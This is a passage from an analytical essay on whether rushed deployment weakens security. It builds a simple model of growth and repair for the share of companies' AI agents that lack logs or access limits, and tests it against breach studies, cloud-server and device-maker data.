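| Kim and Kwon | Accidental breaches | 1.77 times the risk | Published in 2019 | Hospitals that did and didn't pursue federal payments | Adoption, perhaps with some haste |
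| Li and colleagues | Breaches by outsiders | Higher at first, then no clear difference | Published in 2024 | Hospitals with and without cloud storage | Adoption |
| Clement | All breaches | 6% against 3% | 2010–2022 | Merging hospitals and ones that merged at least two years later | Disruption |

Only the first row measures haste itself, and it concerns software quality in general, not security.

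Multiplying the four numerical effects would give about 14 (1.30 × 3.08 × 1.77 × 2), which would raise the chance of a breach at Clement's comparison hospitals from 3% to 43%. The calculation counts some harm twice, because the federal payments encouraged hospitals to use electronic records, and many of Clement's hospitals presumably had such records already. It also treats a warning about untidy code as a breach.

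The average of the four is about 2. It has no clearer meaning, though it looks more sensible, because it depends on which outcome each researcher reported. The mergers that doubled the chance of any breach also multiplied the chance of a hacking breach by five, from 0.52% to 2.6%. Using the hacking figure for the same hospitals would raise the average to 2.8.

### A simple model of growth and repair

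A model can at least keep adoption, haste and repair apart. The one below is an illustration that comes from none of these studies, and its starting numbers are invented. It follows a single control, such as a log of what each agent does, and uses three rates:

- *λ* is growth, the number of new agents each month as a share of existing ones.
- *g* is the share of new agents that start without a log.
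- *r* is the monthly repair rate, the share of agents without a log that gain one.

Suppose companies have *N* agents, of which *U* lack a log. A month later they have (1 + *λ*)*N* agents. Repairs have reduced the old group without logs to (1 − *r*)*U*, and launches have added *gλN* to it. The share without logs stays the same from then on if *U* has grown at the same rate as *N*:

(1 + *λ*)*U* = (1 − *r*)*U* + *gλN*

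Subtracting (1 − *r*)*U* from both sides leaves (*λ* + *r*)*U* = *gλN*, so the share settles at

*U*/*N* = *gλ*/(*λ* + *r*)

This estimate relies on several doubtful assumptions: that all three rates stay constant, that companies are as likely to fix an agent from four years ago as one from last month, and that nobody retires an agent or switches off a log.

| Scenario | Growth (*λ*) | Start without a log (*g*) | Repair (*r*) | Share without a log |
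|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate growth | 5% | 50% | 5% | 25% |
| Fast growth | 20% | 50% | 5% | 40% |
| Fast growth with haste | 20% | 70% | 5% | 56% |
| Fast growth with a secure default | 20% | 10% | 5% | 8% |

Fast growth raises the share from 25% to 40% without making any individual agent less safe. When the number of agents grows by 20% a month, about two-thirds are less than six months old, compared with a quarter at 5% growth, and companies have had little time to fix these newer agents. If a survey found more missing logs at fast-growing companies, the agents' age might therefore explain the result, rather than haste.

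If deadlines raise *g* from 50% to 70%, the share of agents without logs rises from 40% to 56%. For every 100 agents that companies launch in a hurry, 20 more start without a log. Each goes without one for an average of 20 months (1 ÷ 0.05), which adds up to 400 extra agent-months without logs.

### How each position changes the numbers

People who think haste weakens security expect it to raise *g* and perhaps to lower *r*. Faster repair can make up for a bad launch, but it has to be much faster. In the fast-growth example, companies that rush would have to fix 15% of the remaining gaps each month, instead of 5%, to get from 56% back to 40%.

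Those who think speed and security can rise together expect the repair rate *r* to increase with the growth rate *λ*. The share without logs depends only on *g* and the ratio of repair to growth, so it stays at 25% if both rates rise from 5% to 20%. The argument fails if repair stays at 5% while growth speeds up, which is roughly what Google Cloud thinks happens when AI produces changes faster than a team can test them.

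A secure default lowers *g* directly, and liability might both lower *g* and raise *r*. The default has a far larger effect than haste in the table because the assumed effect is 40 points for defaults and 20 points for haste, so the table isn't evidence that defaults matter more.

### What cloud and device data suggest

Real data support a wide range for *g*. In 2024, 58% of newly launched Amazon servers didn't enforce the safer credential service. In 2025, 52 of the 68 manufacturers (76%) that Panesar and colleagues added to their list had no policy for receiving reports of security flaws. A weak default can push the figure higher, as when 97% of organisations on Microsoft's cloud left AI keys enabled.

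None of these figures measures how much a deadline changes *g*. *Racing Against the Clock* (2025) studies how scheduled deadlines affect technical debt, which is closer to the question, but a project can have a lot of technical debt and still have a log. The 20-point effect of haste is therefore a guess. If the true effect were five points, haste would raise the share without logs from 40% to 44%, and that alone would hardly justify delaying a launch.

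Repair rates vary even more. Companies added protection to old Amazon servers at no more than about 0.9% a month, and device manufacturers adopted missing policies at about 0.8% a month. Software flaws are fixed faster, with the median organisation fixing around 10% of its flaws each month, according to Cyentia. The 5% in the first set of examples lies between these figures, but it may be optimistic for a missing log, which a scan for flaws in code wouldn't find.

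The next table varies the repair rate across this range:

| Growth and starting gap | 0.9% repair | 5% repair | 10% repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| *λ* = 5%, *g* = 50% | 42% | 25% | 17% |
| *λ* = 20%, *g* = 50% | 48% | 40% | 33% |
| *λ* = 20%, *g* = 70% | 67% | 56% | 47% |
| *λ* = 20%, *g* = 10% | 10% | 8% | 7% |

During fast growth, the share depends much more on how many new agents launch without a log than on how quickly gaps are repaired. Repairing gaps eleven times as fast only reduces the share from 48% to 33%. Repair matters more when growth is slow. At 1% growth, with half of new agents lacking a log, the share is 26% at the slowest repair rate in the table and about 5% at the fastest.

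At 20% growth a month, a company would have about nine times as many agents after a year, and few companies could keep that up for long. Datadog reports that the share of organisations using Amazon's AI services rose from 13% to 21% in the year to September 2026, or about 4% a month. The share using Google's rose from 17% to 23%, or about 2.5% a month. Organisations that already use these services may keep adding agents, so the number of agents has probably grown faster than these shares.

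Growth will slow eventually, and whether the harm to security lasts will then depend on how quickly companies fix the agents they already have. If companies stopped adding agents when 56% lacked a log, fixing 5% of the remaining unlogged agents each month would bring the share down to 30% within a year. At 0.9% a month, it would still be 50%.

### Where the model already fails

In 2024, 90% of Amazon's servers more than a year old didn't enforce the safer service, compared with 58% of new ones. This contradicts the model, which predicts that older systems should be better protected because companies have had longer to fix them.

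The likely reason is that *g* had fallen. In late 2022 Amazon let customers make the safer service the default for servers built from a particular template, and it turned this on for its own popular version of Linux. In March 2024 it added a setting that covers all new servers in a region. Datadog's *From detection to enforcement* reports that the share of servers that didn't enforce the safer service was 93% in the company's early study and 79% in 2023. By 2024 it was 68%. The formula for a settled share doesn't apply when new systems keep getting safer. If suppliers improve their defaults for agents, the agents that companies rushed out in 2025 could become the least secure ones those companies have.

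Device manufacturers fit the model better. Among those that stayed on the list in 2025, 43% had a policy, compared with 24% of newcomers. Some of this difference comes from weak companies going out of business rather than from companies adopting a policy they had lacked.

The model also gives reason to doubt the projection that every manufacturer will have a policy by about 2040. In 2025 the newcomers equalled 15% of the previous year's list, and about 9% of the remaining companies without a policy adopted one. If every year were like that, the share of manufacturers without a policy would level off at about 47%, or about 44% after adjusting for the companies that closed and those that dropped their policies. The two methods barely differ for 2026, when Panesar and colleagues expect about 43% of manufacturers to have a policy and the adjusted model gives 44%. New European rules could push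 the actual share above both estimates.

Repairs of software flaws slow down over time, so the assumption of a constant repair rate is wrong. Cyentia found that half of flaws were still open after 243 days, 42% after a year, 28% after two years and 10% after five. This means that companies fixed about 7% of the remaining flaws each month in the first year, 3.3% in the second and 2.8% after that. If repairs had continued at the pace of the first 243 days, only about 0.5% of flaws would still have been open after five years.

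Repair can seem to slow down even if every team keeps working at the same pace. Quick teams fix their flaws early, so most of the old flaws that remain belong to slow teams. Whether the slowdown is real or only apparent, a single average rate overstates how quickly old flaws get fixed. Flaws in third-party code took even longer, with half still open after 358 days.

An average can also hide differences between companies. In 2024, Datadog found that the average organisation enforced the safer service on 47% of its servers, but only 32% of all servers had this protection. Organisations with many servers must therefore have protected a smaller share of them. A model based on the average organisation would underestimate how many servers were exposed.

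### What changes with agents

The model counts agents without a control, but the harm also depends on the total number of agents and what each can do. At 20% monthly growth, 100 agents become about 890 in a year. If 40% lack a control throughout, the number without it rises from 40 to about 357. Managers could therefore report an unchanged percentage to the board while the company's exposure grew about ninefold.

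An agent without an access limit can do more harm when it has more autonomy. Suppose a company halves the share of such agents but lets every agent take twice as many actions without approval. If harm rises in proportion to unapproved actions, the company is no safer than before. That assumption is crude, because twice as many draft replies may do no extra damage, while permission to issue refunds could do a lot.

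Repair also can't undo some of what an agent has already done. Suppose growth stops when 56 of a company's 100 agents lack an access limit, and each of the 56 has a 2% chance a month of leaking customer records until someone adds the limit. At a repair rate of 5% a month, the company can expect about 22 leaks before all the agents are fixed (56 × 0.02 ÷ 0.05). At 0.9% a month, it can expect about 124.

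Agents may lose controls after launch as well, because staff widen their permissions or have too little time to review their requests. If a share *k* of protected agents loses the control each month, the settled share becomes

(*gλ* + *k*)/(*λ* + *r* + *k*)

This can undo much of the benefit of a secure default. With *k* at 2%, the share without the control rises from 8% to 15% when growth is 20%. When growth is 5%, it rises from 5% to 21%, because the company has fewer new, protected agents to offset the losses. So a company that relies on a secure default needs to keep checking that the protection is still there.

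Logging may be much easier to repair than access limits. A company that can turn on logging for all its agents at once has an *r* close to 100% for that month.

### Predictions that could prove the model wrong

A company could test the model by recording when it launched each agent, whether the team was rushed, and which controls the agent had each month.

If *g* and *r* are constant, older agents should lack controls less often than new ones. With the starting numbers, 50% of agents would lack a log at launch and 27% a year later. If older agents are worse, the company should track a group launched in the same month. If the group improves steadily, newer agents probably started with better defaults. If it doesn't improve, the company isn't repairing its agents, or is removing controls as fast as it adds them.

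Growth alone shouldn't make an agent worse at a given age. Three-month-old agents at fast-growing companies should therefore have as many controls as three-month-old agents at slow-growing ones. If they have fewer, fast growth probably comes with rushed launches or leaves too few people to make repairs.

Haste should produce a gap at launch that later shrinks. If 70% of rushed agents and 50% of similar unhurried ones start without a log, the 20-point difference should fall to about 11 points after a year if 5% of the missing logs are added each month. If the difference stays at 20 points, that would mean the rushed teams are also slower to make repairs. If there is no difference at launch or later, haste hasn't affected that control.

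A new secure default should protect new agents immediately and leave existing ones as they are. If repair stays at 5% a month, the share of all agents without the control should move halfway to its new level in about three months with 20% monthly growth, or seven months with 5% growth. If the share hardly moves, teams are probably turning the default off.

Finally, the share without a control should fall when growth slows, even without extra effort. In the first two scenarios, it would drop from 40% to 25% as monthly growth fell from 20% to 5%. If it stayed at 40%, repair must have slowed too, perhaps because managers moved the people doing it to another project.
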